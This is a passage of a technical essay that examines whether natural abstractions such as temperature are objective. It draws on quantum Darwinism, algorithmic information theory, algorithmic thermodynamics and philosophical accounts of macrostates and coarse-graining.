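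### A theorem for any interaction

One might worry that this agreement occurs only in specially chosen models. Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013), in *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, prove that part of it always occurs. Suppose a system with $d$ distinguishable states starts out uncorrelated with $n$ other systems, and they all then interact in any way whatever. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of the $n$ parts, what reaches that part is close to the result of one fixed measurement on the system, possibly blurred. The measurement is the same for all these parts, so observers who each see one of them can't learn the answers to different questions. The distance from this ideal, on a scale from 0 to 2, is at most

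$$\left(\frac{27\,\ln 2\; d^6\log_2 d}{n\,\delta^3}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For a single qubit with $10^{15}$ environment parts and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.01. With the same environment, the bound exceeds 2 once the system has five qubits, and so excludes nothing. The theorem therefore covers every kind of interaction but is informative only for very small systems, not for the complete microstate of a chunk of gas. Brandão and colleagues think the formula could be improved, but they show that the bound must depend on $d$ in some way.

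The theorem also doesn't guarantee that parts of the environment contain information about the system. After a random interaction, any part smaller than half the environment typically contains almost none. Brandão and colleagues therefore distinguish the objectivity of observables, which is general, from the objectivity of outcomes, which depends on the interactions found in nature. If $t$ observers can each identify the outcome with an error of at most $\epsilon$, they will all agree with probability at least $1 - 6t\epsilon^{1/4}$. For ten observers and an error of one in a trillion, that bound is 94%.

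The theorem guarantees neither redundancy nor mediation, so the answer to its common question is only a candidate for a natural latent. Physicists call mediation between the fragments "strong independence". Thao Le and Alexandra Olaya-Castro proved in 2019 that a strict form of quantum Darwinism and strong independence both hold for exactly those states in which the fragments carry perfectly distinguishable records and are otherwise uncorrelated. In such a state, the recorded outcome is an exact natural latent.

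### Nine qubits and 1.83 bits

Experimenters tested quantum Darwinism with photons and with defects in diamond in 2018 and 2019. Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025) write in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* that those tests showed only limited signs of it, in special states or with few environment qubits. Their own experiment used a superconducting quantum processor.

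In one part, two entangled qubits were the system and ten others stood in for photons. Each of the ten interacted with the system through a randomly chosen operation, and so made an imperfect record of it. Zhu and colleagues then measured the environment and reconstructed the system's state for each result. As they increased the environment from two qubits to ten, these states clustered around the two pointer states. They calculated the mutual information for this part numerically instead of measuring it.

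They did measure it in a smaller circuit, with one system qubit, four environment qubits and four more that could disturb the environment. At the ideal setting, a single environment qubit already held about 1 bit, the system's full entropy. Adding more made little difference until the fragment included all four, when the mutual information rose to 1.83 bits, out of a theoretical maximum of 2.

The theory predicts these values, so the experiment is good evidence that quantum mechanics produces redundant records in this kind of circuit. It is weaker evidence about everyday objects, because Zhu and colleagues designed the interactions, and the four disturbing qubits had no effect at the ideal setting. Although they suggest that such work could help settle the measurement problem, standard collapse, Bohmian and many-worlds accounts all predict practically the same 1.83 bits.

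### Where does the system end?

Of the theories in physics, quantum Darwinism comes closest to explaining why observers agree by starting from the world itself rather than from observers' models of it, but two of its ingredients don't obviously come from the world.

The quantum arguments already assume the Born weights. To find the entropy of a fragment, physicists average over everything outside it, an operation called the partial trace. *Timeless Histories* (2023) notes that the operation is plain mathematics, but its physical meaning depends on the Born rule. The distance in Brandão and colleagues' theorem also depends on the rule, because it measures how well someone could distinguish two processes, which is a Born probability. Zurek accepts the point, and his paper on envariance recovers the pointer states without the partial trace. This removes the circularity if his derivation of the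 Born rule succeeds. Perfect records avoid the problem more simply, because whether two record states are perfectly distinguishable doesn't depend on their weights. Imperfect records still require some way to decide which errors are small.

The other ingredient is the division into system and environment. Zurek lists "the Universe consists of systems" among his axioms. Two qubits in the state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ share 2 bits, but one can divide the same four-dimensional space into a different pair of qubits, for which the state is $|0\rangle|0\rangle$ and the shared information is zero. *Decoherence* (2014) concludes that decoherence depends on the chosen division and that no division is privileged. *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology* (2012) objects that accounts of how the classical world emerges usually assume the boundaries in advance.

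Brandão and colleagues can reply that any subsystem can count as the system, but they still need a list of subsystems. Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, try to derive the division into subsystems from the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how the state evolves. They look for a division in which the system's pointer states become entangled with the environment only slowly and stay close to classical paths. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) simplifies the search to finding the division whose parts interact most weakly.

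These proposals don't depend on anybody's knowledge, which is an advance on choosing the division by hand. But Carroll and Singh select for classical behaviour, so we should expect their systems to behave classically, and their measure of entanglement uses the weights again. *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) argues that infinitely many physically different divisions would still remain.

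The obvious solution is to treat location as a further physical fact. Forces act locally and observers occupy particular places, so photons that arrive in different places are natural fragments for any such observer. Wentworth makes the same choice when he divides a gas into regions of space. The choice is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the information theory or the quantum state.

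## Can the theorems be stated without probabilities?

Every candidate so far is a way to justify the weights in $P$. One could instead drop $P$ and measure the information in a single object by the length of its shortest description. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed this in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, stresses that this measure applies to an individual object without assuming that the object comes from some set or distribution. Theorems about shortest descriptions could therefore apply to the one history that actually happens.

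### The shortest program

Choose a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and write all data as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short loop prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million. The conditional complexity $K(y|x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when the computer also has $x$. The algorithmic mutual information

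$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y)$$

is the number of bits you save by describing $x$ and $y$ together.

Another universal computer $V$ would give different lengths. But $U$ can run any program for $V$ with an emulator whose length doesn't depend on the program, and $V$ can do the same for $U$. So there is a constant $c$ such that $|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$ for every string $x$, a result called the invariance theorem.

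Complexities obey nearly the same rules as entropies. According to *Information Distance* (2010), for example, $K(x,y)$ equals $K(x) + K(y|x)$ up to a logarithmic error. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, cite a theorem that the algorithmic mutual information between two strings drawn from a distribution $P$ differs, on average, from the ordinary mutual information by at most about twice the complexity of $P$.

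That difference can be large for a one-point distribution. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are two copies of the same million coin tosses, and $P$ gives this pair probability 1. The ordinary mutual information is zero, because nothing is uncertain. The algorithmic mutual information is about a million bits, because a very short program can print one copy given the other. So two parts of a single deterministic history can share algorithmic information.

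### Natural latents for single strings

Wentworth and Lorell restate their theorem in terms of descriptions in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal reasoner that looks for short programs to reproduce its observations. In the story, one inductor orders an unfamiliar drink by pointing at somebody's glass, and another serves the right drink. The puzzle is how they agree on what counts as the same drink after so little communication.

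The latent $\Lambda$ is now a string. Strings $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ supply whatever it leaves out, so the computer prints $x_i$ from $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$. Mediation requires the combined length of $\Lambda$, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ to be within $\epsilon$ bits of the length of the shortest such description of both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Redundancy requires that, for each $x_i$ alone, the combined length of $\Lambda$ and some suitable $\phi_i$ is within $\epsilon$ bits of the length of the shortest description of $x_i$.

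For example, let $s$, $a$ and $b$ be three separate runs of 1,000 coin tosses. Let $x_1$ be $s$ followed by $a$, and $x_2$ be $s$ followed by $b$. The table shows how many bits it takes to describe the strings with different latents, ignoring small overheads.

| Latent | Both strings | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Nothing | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
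| All of $x_1$ | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Shortest possible | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Only $s$ reaches the minimum in every column. An empty latent fails mediation by 1,000 bits, and $x_1$ fails redundancy by 1,000 bits.

In general, if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon$ bits and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon'$ bits, then

$$K(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \leq O\big(\epsilon + \epsilon' + \log K(x_1,x_2)\big).$$

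If both latents satisfy both conditions, a short program computes each from the other.

The proof resembles the probabilistic one. Since $\phi_i$ leads from $\Lambda$ to $x_i$, its length is at least $K(x_i|\Lambda)$. Apart from logarithmic terms, mediation therefore gives

$$K(\Lambda) + K(x_1|\Lambda) + K(x_2|\Lambda) \leq K(x_1,x_2) + \epsilon \leq K(\Lambda,x_1,x_2) + \epsilon,$$

which means that $I(x_1:x_2|\Lambda) \leq \epsilon$. Redundancy makes $\Lambda'$ part of a nearly shortest program for $x_i$. Very few programs that short print $x_i$, so someone who has $x_i$ needs only a few more bits to pick out the right one, and $K(\Lambda'|x_i)$ is small. The two-step derivation of the probabilistic bound then works with $K$ in place of $H$.

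To sort many drinks into kinds, the inductors look for a division in which drinks of the same kind have a natural latent and drinks of different kinds share no information. Such a division is unique if it exists. But real drinks of different kinds share information, since they are all liquids in containers, so Wentworth and Lorell let the computer consult a database of background knowledge that both inductors have. The choice of database also matters for the gas. If the database leaves out the temperature, the man who set the heater shares it as a latent with everyone else, but if the database includes the temperature, the latent is empty again.

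### Which strings have natural latents?

One reader who reviewed the post notes that it contains no rigorous examples or existence proofs, and suggests feeding random strings to a complicated program that always halts and using its outputs as the $x_i$. The reviewer expects the program to be a natural latent with high probability. But each output also has to reveal the program. If a program contained a million random bits of unused code and just printed its input, its outputs would share nothing. The strings in the table meet this condition because both begin with $s$, and a simple counting argument (below) shows that nearly all choices of $s$, $a$ and $b$ work.

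However, a reply under the post points out that most sets of strings have no such latent, because one can exist only if whatever any two strings share is also present in all the others.

Even two strings can share information without having a natural latent. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) gives the example of a random line and a random point on it, in a plane whose coordinates come from a finite field of $2^n$ elements. With $n = 1{,}000$, the point takes 2,000 bits (two coordinates), the line takes 2,000 bits (a slope and an intercept), and the pair takes 3,000 bits. These are the same three numbers as for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the table, so the point and the line also share 1,000 bits. But no string of 1,000 bits is easy to compute from the point alone and also from the line alone, which rules out a natural latent. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic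 information theory* (2017) makes the general point that the complexities of two strings and of the pair don't determine whether the strings have an extractable common part.

A more awkward problem for gases is that the theorem doesn't constrain temperature, because its error term is larger than the whole latent. A chunk of $10^{20}$ molecules determines its temperature to about one part in $10^{10}$, which takes about 33 bits to write down. A full description of the chunk takes something like $10^{22}$ bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that, which sets the scale of the error term, is about 73. The theorem is much better suited to latents with thousands of bits or more, such as the genome that two cells of the same animal share.

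### Signal, noise and causes

The division of a description into $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$ has an older relative. If $x$ belongs to a finite set $B$, you can describe $x$ by describing $B$ and then giving the position of $x$ in a list of its members, so up to a constant

$$K(x) \leq K(B) + \log_2|B|.$$

*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* explains that the goal in algorithmic statistics is to find the set that makes the right-hand side smallest. For a string of a million bits with 900,000 ones in otherwise random places, a good choice is the set of all strings with that length and that number of ones. Describing the set takes a few dozen bits, and giving the string's position in it takes about 469,000. A set that reaches the minimum is called an algorithmic sufficient statistic, and for most microstates of a gas the macrostate is one. Some strings have no simple set that comes close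 to the minimum.

The set that contains only $x$ always reaches the minimum, so algorithmic statistics needs an extra rule to select the simplest set that does. Wentworth and Lorell don't need this rule, because redundancy prevents $\Lambda$ from containing anything that the other strings lack.

Mediation has a relative too. Janzing and Schölkopf wanted to infer causes from single objects, such as two similar texts, where there are no repeated samples to do statistics on. They draw a causal graph with strings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ as its nodes. Their algorithmic Markov condition requires that, given the shortest description of its direct causes, each string shares no further information with any string that isn't one of its effects. Equivalently,

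$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_j K(x_j|pa_j^*)$$

up to a constant, where $pa_j^*$ is the shortest description of the direct causes of $x_j$. Mediation is the special case in which $\Lambda$ is the only cause of every $x_i$.

Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition from a model in which direct causes and a noise string together determine each string, and the noise strings share no information. This last assumption is about the actual noise strings, so it is true or false of a single world, unlike the assumption of independent noise in the statistical version. They also prove the inequality that the Telephone Theorem needs. If $x$ and $y$ share no information given the shortest description of $z$, then $x$ shares no more information with $y$ than with $z$, up to a constant.

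The length of the overlap between two strings is a poor guide to how much information they share. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 bits. A match that long would normally suggest that they had been in touch. But if the bits are the binary digits of π, a short program can print them, so the two strings share very little information and coincidence is a reasonable explanation.

### If the universe has a short description

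The digits of π also point to the main difficulty. In a deterministic world, a computer could print the state $x_t$ at time $t$ by starting from the initial state and running the laws, so up to a constant

$$K(x_t) \leq K(\text{laws}) + K(x_0) + K(t).$$

Specifying the time adds almost nothing. The universe is less than $2^{203}$ Planck times old (the Planck time is about $5\times10^{-44}$ seconds), so by the estimate in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, any time up to the present takes under 219 bits.

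Suppose the laws and the initial state take 1,000 bits each. The whole present state of the universe then takes about 2,200 bits. Describing a chunk of gas takes a few hundred more bits to give its location. Two distant chunks share the 2,200 bits, and if neither chunk has a shorter description, you can recover those bits from either one. The natural latent is then the program that generates the history of the universe. The temperature fails mediation badly, because someone who knows it could still save over 2,000 bits by describing the chunks together. The string that repeats every 15 bits behaved the same way.

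Max Tegmark argues in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that the universe may be this simple, however complicated it looks. A reply, *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, objects that the real issue is whether physics deals with algorithmic information or only with apparent information. That is a fair objection to Tegmark, but it doesn't help Wentworth and Lorell, whose theorem is about algorithmic information.

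On the many-worlds view, a gas on a single branch could be incompressible even if the universe isn't. A simple quantum state can contain an enormous number of branches, and to describe one branch you have to say how each random event turned out on it. Most branches have long descriptions, but some have very regular outcomes and short descriptions. Defining "most" requires the Born weights or some other measure.

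### Incompressible by what count?

The simplest solution is to assume that the initial state has no short description. Nearly all strings are like this. There are fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each prints at most one string. So less than a fraction $2^{-c}$ of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ have complexity below $n-c$. With $c = 20$, that is less than one in a million.

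Incompressibility delivers a lot. Suppose the temperature confines one chunk of gas to a set $B_1$ of microstates and another chunk to $B_2$. Up to small terms, $x_1$ takes at most $\log_2|B_1|$ bits to describe and $x_2$ at most $\log_2|B_2|$. If the pair takes at least $\log_2|B_1| + \log_2|B_2| - c$ bits, subtraction gives

$$I(x_1:x_2\,|\,B_1,B_2) \leq c.$$

This is mediation for complete microstates within one world, which neither typicality nor frequencies could provide. Unlike the law that Barrett and colleagues proposed, incompressibility also constrains finite strings. If a million-bit string has a complexity of at least 999,900 bits, then between about 49.3% and 50.7% of its bits are ones, ignoring the additive constant that depends on the choice of computer.

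Whether the initial state is incompressible is a fact about the world. But the usual reason to believe it is incompressible is that nearly all strings are, and this reasoning counts every string equally. On a fine grid of positions and momenta, counting cells equally amounts to using the Liouville measure, so this argument has the same gap as the one from typicality. One could instead make incompressibility a law, as Barrett and colleagues do with their kind of randomness, and the law would then replace $P$.

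A low-entropy start is also a problem, because reversible dynamics hardly change the complexity of a full microstate. After $N$ molecules spread out from the left half of a box, $c$ is still at least about $N$, so the bound allows the two halves to share $N$ bits, as in the earlier calculation with entropies. An incompressible start therefore can't guarantee that large parts of the gas are independent later.

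### Programs that take too long

No real observer could run the 2,200-bit program, because it would have to simulate the universe from the beginning. If we counted only programs that finish within some time limit, they could not reconstruct the shared history, and the chunks would look independent given their temperature. Janzing and Schölkopf give a similar example from cryptography. An encrypted text shares a lot of information with the original, but if the encryption is good, no efficient method will find any of it without the key.

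However, the proof of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem relies on the rule that $K(x,y)$ equals both $K(x)+K(y|x)$ and $K(y)+K(x|y)$, and this rule can fail when computation time is limited. Suppose $x$ is a pair of random 1,000-bit primes and $y$ is their product. Describing the primes first takes about 2,000 bits, and the product then needs no extra bits. Describing the product first also takes about 2,000 bits, but identifying the primes then takes hundreds more unless the computer has time to factor the product. The reviewer who asked for examples also asked whether the theorem carries over to efficiently computable versions of complexity, and this failure is a reason to doubt that it does so without changes.

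Someone also has to set the limit. It could come from physics, for instance how much computation the matter around an observer could perform, but it would still be a limit on observers.

### The entropy of a single state

Physicists have used complexity to define entropy without an ensemble. Charles Bennett proposed $K(x)$ itself as the entropy of a state, and Zurek added the uncertainty that remains after a measurement. Péter Gács defined the entropy of a coarse-grained cell $x$ with volume $\pi(x)$ as

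$$S(x) = K(x) + \log_2\pi(x).$$

If the cell is a macrostate, its description is short, so $S$ is practically the Boltzmann entropy. If the cells are tiny and equal in size, all the differences in $S$ between them come from $K(x)$.

*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* gives an example of what this achieves. A robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The entropy of the resulting distribution implies that the battery can do about half a charge's worth of work. That is only an average, since the battery is either full or empty. The algorithmic entropy of the actual state gives the right amount of work in both cases.

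The same paper proves a second law for $S$. Except with probability $\delta$, the entropy falls over any period by at most $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits, plus a constant and the complexity of the period's length. But this theorem requires probabilities for moving from one cell to another. The paper sets each probability to the fraction of the first cell's volume that moves into the second, and assumes that the resulting process is a Markov chain. It therefore avoids a distribution over states but still uses a uniform distribution inside every cell.

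Janzing has tried to derive the second law without probabilities. The abstract of his talk *Causal inference rules for algorithmic dependences* (2018) proposes that the initial state and the dynamics share no algorithmic information. It follows that $K$ can't fall by more than a constant. But Ebtekar and Hutter point out that $K$ also can't rise by more than the complexity of the dynamics. For any laws that people could write down, this is far too little to notice in a thermodynamic experiment. Their objection rules out the proposal as an explanation of why entropy rises by large amounts.

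### Which computer?

Although complexity makes no mention of chance, it is closely related to a probability. Feed $U$ a program made of coin tosses, and the probability that it prints $s$ is

$$P_U(s) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=s} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. Up to a constant, $K(s) = -\log_2 P_U(s)$. A theory based on $K$ is therefore much like a theory based on one particular distribution, and to choose the computer is to choose that distribution.

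Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much a string's complexity can depend on the choice of universal computer. An ordinary universal computer can be modified so that it prints a particular string $s$ of a million random bits when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the modified computer ignores the 1 and runs the rest as usual. It is still universal, but it gives $s$ a complexity of 1 instead of about a million.

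Müller hoped to exclude such computers because they are hard to emulate on ordinary ones. The idea was to let universal computers emulate one another at random and see how often each one turns up in the long run. However, Müller proved that no stable long-run distribution over all of them exists. Even for restricted classes of computers, systematically renaming the strings gives an equally good alternative, and Müller expects every other attempt to fail for this reason. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes choosing a computer as equivalent to choosing an encoding, and suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding. The problem is similar to the one "grue" posed for best systems.

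The choice of computer makes little practical difference to entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter consider two computers so different that each needs a 12-gigabyte emulator for the other, and calculate that the entropies defined using them would still differ by at most $10^{-12}$ joules per kelvin. They also suggest that physics may favour some computers, since a microscopic processor has no room for a million hidden bits, but they haven't yet made this rigorous.

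Natural latents are more sensitive to the choice of computer. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both inductors use the same computer, and remark that one could allow for different computers by adding the emulator's length to $\epsilon$. A twelve-gigabyte emulator is about $10^{11}$ bits long, which is negligible next to the entropy of a gas but three billion times the 33 or so bits needed to write down its temperature. Emulators between real programming languages are much shorter, but one that fits in 33 bits is hardly plausible.

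$K$ is uncomputable whichever of these computers we use. A program that prints $x$ gives an upper bound on $K(x)$, but a theorem of Chaitin's rules out proving large lower bounds for particular strings. So we can't prove that the chunks of a particular gas are independent given its temperature. At best, we can say that this holds for most microstates, which again depends on how we count them.

Müller's later work accepts that the theory starts with an observer. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) replaces the question of what the world is like with the question of what you should expect to experience next. The probabilities of the observer's next experience come from Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Müller doesn't assume an external world or laws of physics, and tries to explain why observers would still seem to find simple probabilistic laws. This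 reverses Wentworth's territory-first approach, because Müller starts with the probabilities and has to derive the territory from them.

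## Which comes first, the macroscopic variables or the probabilities?

Unlike Müller, most physicists start with a few macrovariables, such as energy and volume, and assign equal probability to all microstates with the same values of those variables. In the natural abstraction argument, this distribution is a premise, and energy counts as natural because it summarises the gas under that distribution. The argument is circular if physicists made the distribution uniform given the energy because they had already chosen energy as a macrovariable.

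### A natural latent made to order

Jaynes's rule of maximising entropy makes the circularity easy to see, because it turns any quantity $T$ whose average you fix into a sufficient statistic. The rule gives each microstate $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda T(x)}$. Two microstates with the same $T$ then have equal probabilities whatever $\lambda$ is, so once you know $T$, the rest of the microstate gives no further evidence about $\lambda$.

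$T$ can be the energy, but it can also be the number of molecules whose speed in metres per second rounds to a prime. In ordinary air, about one molecule in six has such a speed. Suppose somebody fixes the average of this number instead of the energy, caps the speeds so that the probabilities can add up to 1, and considers shares of 10% and 30% equally likely. Given either share, the rule makes the molecules independent, so two distant chunks of the gas are independent too. A few hundred molecules from either chunk are enough to tell which share is right. The share of prime speeds is therefore a 1-bit natural latent, like the temperature in the box that somebody heated on a coin toss.

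This latent doesn't last, because collisions change the molecules' speeds. Within a few billionths of a second the share is back near one in six, whatever it was at the start. Collisions don't change the total energy. The dynamics might therefore resolve the circularity, but the definition of a natural latent between two chunks at one moment doesn't include collisions.

### Can observers choose what to track?

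Wentworth thinks that observers have little freedom in the matter. In 2024 another alignment researcher asked him whether pressure would still be a natural abstraction for someone who cared only about the exact position of one molecule. He said that it would. The molecule's later position is part of the gas's later microstate, and pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything that earlier observations reveal about that microstate. (If someone cares only about a detail too fine to predict at all, an empty summary is good enough.)

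The researcher objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help anyone find the molecule. Wentworth replied that you can't choose which macrostates to track, because your observations determine what you can distinguish. If the observations are imprecise, chaos leaves only pressure, volume and temperature useful for prediction, and you can only choose whether to discard some of that information too.

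It follows that an observer with different sensors could have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed when the researcher said so. This is a significant concession, since a property of the physical gas shouldn't depend on anyone's sensors. Both still expect capable observers to converge. Wentworth compares some goals to a game in which you learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it helps to gather resources and information that would be useful under any rules, so agents that can pick up new abstractions when they need them should do better at such goals. Human eyes can't see infrared, for example, but people have built thermal cameras. As agents add instruments, the senses they started with should matter less and less. The researcher found this plausible but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

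However, new instruments only add distinctions. Two observers who share all their instruments can distinguish everything that either could before. Jaynes's chemists distinguished two kinds of argon where their predecessors had recognized one. With enough instruments, everyone would agree on the complete microstate, which isn't a summary. Observers who converge on a summary must also have a common reason to ignore most of what they could detect.

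One possible reason to prefer some macroscopic variables is that they are useful for predicting or controlling many others. The researcher rejected this as circular too, because it depends on which others you count. For example, four equally likely microstates can be divided into two pairs in three ways (12|34, 13|24 and 14|23), and each division carries no information about either of the others. More generally, when microstates are equally likely, relabelling them can turn any partition into any other with cells of the same sizes. If all partitions count equally, two such partitions are therefore informative about the same number of others.

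On this view, pressure seems special to people because people are coarse patterns of the same sort, which is why we can track pressure and why it can kill us. The exact position of an electron is hard to track and rarely affects anyone's survival. A universe that looks like noise to us might contain other observers who coarse-grain it differently and find it orderly.

The relabelling argument shows that a list of microstates alone has no preferred partition. But a gas also has laws of motion, and shuffling the labels turns simple local laws into complicated ones.

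*Margot's Shortform* makes a related argument against the idea that capable AI systems will all converge on one objective model of reality. Part of the argument is that microphysics doesn't determine a coarse-graining, so observers have to impose one. One of Margot's examples is that Boltzmann entropy depends on the size of the cells into which we divide the space of microstates to count them. This example is weak because, for a fixed number of molecules, changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every macrostate. The choice of macrostates is a more serious matter, but to show that it is arbitrary, one would have to show that the dynamics don't favour any choice over the others.

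### Macrostates as a relation

The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker accept that macrostates are relative to an observer but deny that this makes them subjective, because they think macrostates come from a physical interaction between observer and system. Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó's *How macrostates come about?* turns this into a definition. A partition of the system's microstates consists of macrostates if it matches some partition of the observer's microstates one to one across the joint states that the interaction allows. In those joint states, the observer's cell determines the system's cell and vice versa.

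One of their examples has two observers and a system with three microstates, and only three joint states are possible.

| First observer | Second observer | System |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $y_1$ | $z_1$ |
| $x_1$ | $y_2$ | $z_2$ |
| $x_2$ | $y_2$ | $z_3$ |

The first observer can tell $z_3$ from the other two microstates, and the second can tell $z_1$ from the other two. Both have macrostates, but the only partition they share puts all three microstates in a single cell.

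This definition needs no probabilities, because it depends only on what is possible. The finest macrostates are the Gács–Körner common part of observer and system, which is fragile. If a thermometer could ever misread by a degree, however rarely, neighbouring macrostates would merge. Gömöri and colleagues therefore also allow a weaker notion, in which the observer's state supports a reliable statistical inference about the system, but defining "reliable" requires probabilities.

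A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer could in principle partition a gas differently, but in practice their readings agree. Gömöri and colleagues show that if two instruments agree perfectly, and the readings of one correspond to macrostates of the gas, then the readings of the other correspond to the same macrostates. They regard the temperature, an inherent property of the gas, as the common cause of the readings. The pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas also obey the gas law whether or not anyone measures them. According to Hemmo and Shenker, it is "a contingent fact about the structure of human beings" that the macrostates people can distinguish overlap with the ones that obey such laws.

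The physicist Carlo Rovelli applies a similar idea to the whole universe. He suggests that the entropy of the early universe may have been low only relative to the few variables through which our part of the universe interacts with the rest. The truth of the Past Hypothesis would then depend partly on which variables those are.

A territory-first theory needs the laws, not the instruments, to pick out the macrostates.

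### Variables that predict themselves

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, start with whatever somebody can observe and let the dynamics correct it. Two histories of observations belong to the same "causal state" if they lead to the same probabilities for all future observations:

$$P(\text{future}\,|\,h) = P(\text{future}\,|\,h').$$

The causal states always form a Markov chain, even if the original observations don't. They predict future observations as well as the whole history does, and no coarser grouping of histories can do that.

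On the earlier dial, where you can see only which half the hand is in, one reading doesn't predict the next, but two successive readings do. The causal states are the four quadrants, so an observer who began with halves would discover the quadrants. Physicists do something similar with magnets. A magnet's response to a field depends on the fields it was previously exposed to, but physicists can replace that history with one extra variable, the magnet's present magnetisation.

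The procedure can also remove distinctions. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals look the same from either end. If a physicist recorded their average direction as an arrow, which of the two opposite ways it pointed would be pure chance, so merging opposite arrows would lose no predictive power.

For Shalizi and Moore, macrostates are therefore partly subjective and partly objective. People choose what to observe and predict, and the dynamics then determine which variables they need. Different choices generally lead to different causal states, since "Nature has no preferred questions".

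But the causal states also depend on $P$. Suppose a sensor reads the moving string one bit at a time. If the bits are fair and independent, every history predicts the same future, so there is only one causal state. If they come from a coin of unknown bias, the causal state is the bias, which can be determined from an endless history. If the string repeats every 15 bits, the causal state is the last 15 bits. Shalizi and Moore acknowledge that they simply assume it is legitimate to treat a mechanical system statistically. They expect the justification to come from ergodic theory, together with the assumption that the world's initial conditions are "generic".

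*Generalized Stat Mech* derives a version of the second law without probabilities, by counting microstates, much as Jaynes did by comparing volumes. The derivation assumes that each macrostate always evolves into exactly one later macrostate. This assumption fails whenever something microscopic has a visible effect, as with a Geiger counter or a roulette wheel. Where it holds only approximately, one probably needs statistics to say how good the approximation is.

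### When is it safe to throw details away?

Many physicists justify coarse-graining by the limits of measurement. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, argues that coarse-graining looks subjective because of this justification, and that the justification is wrong. Some partitions that match our instruments have no useful dynamics. Physicists also derive equations for diffusion without consulting the resolution of a microscope, and they don't change those equations when microscopes improve.

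Robertson's own criterion for a good coarse-graining is autonomy. A coarse-graining splits a probability density $\rho$ into a relevant part $\rho_r$ and an irrelevant part $\rho_{ir}$, and it is autonomous if $\rho_r$ evolves by a law that doesn't involve $\rho_{ir}$. The centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge is a definite quantity, but it isn't useful if the only way to predict it is to follow each person and average again.

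To test for autonomy, compare two ways of making a prediction. Let $U$ be one step of the exact dynamics, and let $\Pi$ be the operation that smooths a density evenly over each cell. You can follow the exact dynamics for $n$ steps and smooth once at the end, or you can smooth at the start and again after every step. The density is "forwards compatible" with the coarse-graining if both ways give the same answer:

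$$\Pi\,U^n\rho = (\Pi\,U)^n\,\Pi\rho.$$

The halves of the dial fail this test. Suppose the hand is equally likely to be in either quadrant of the right half. Two ticks later it is certainly in the left half. But if you smooth after the first tick, when the hand could be in either half, you spread the probability evenly over all four quadrants, and after the second tick the left half has a probability of only 1/2. The spin echo fails too, because smoothing would discard the correlations that bring the magnetisation back.

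This is a good reply to Margot, because which coarse-grainings are autonomous doesn't depend on the preferences of whoever proposes them. te Vrugt (2021) adds that physicists use coarse-graining to predict the approach to equilibrium very successfully, which suggests the method has some value despite the philosophical objections. Robertson concedes that human interests and abilities influence which autonomous patterns people find and use, but thinks this is equally true of every other science.

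But her test applies to a density and a coarse-graining together. In the multibaker maps, for example, the same partition can pass or fail depending on the distribution of the hidden digits. Robertson considers Wallace's proposal that the initial density should be simple, meaning one can write it down directly without describing it as a later stage of another density. That condition is sensible, but it means the justification for the macrovariables already relies on a choice of probabilities.

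### Partition and prior as a pair

Research on observational entropy makes the dependence explicit. Suppose a measurement finds a system in cell $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the cell has volume $V_i$. The observational entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{V_i}.$$

*Observational entropy with general quantum priors* (Bai, Šafránek and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formula contains a hidden uniform prior, in addition to the partition and the measurement results. The entropy can be interpreted as the difficulty of inferring the original state from the results, and the formula assumes that this inference starts from a uniform prior. The paper generalises the formula to other priors, partly because a uniform prior is impossible for some systems, such as those with infinitely many distinguishable states.

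Suppose a system has four microstates in two cells, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with true probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The measurement finds each cell half the time. Someone with a uniform prior would divide each half evenly and infer a probability of 0.25 for every microstate. That distribution has an entropy of 2 bits, while the true one has 1.72. Someone whose prior favours the first microstate in each cell by four to one would recover the true probabilities.

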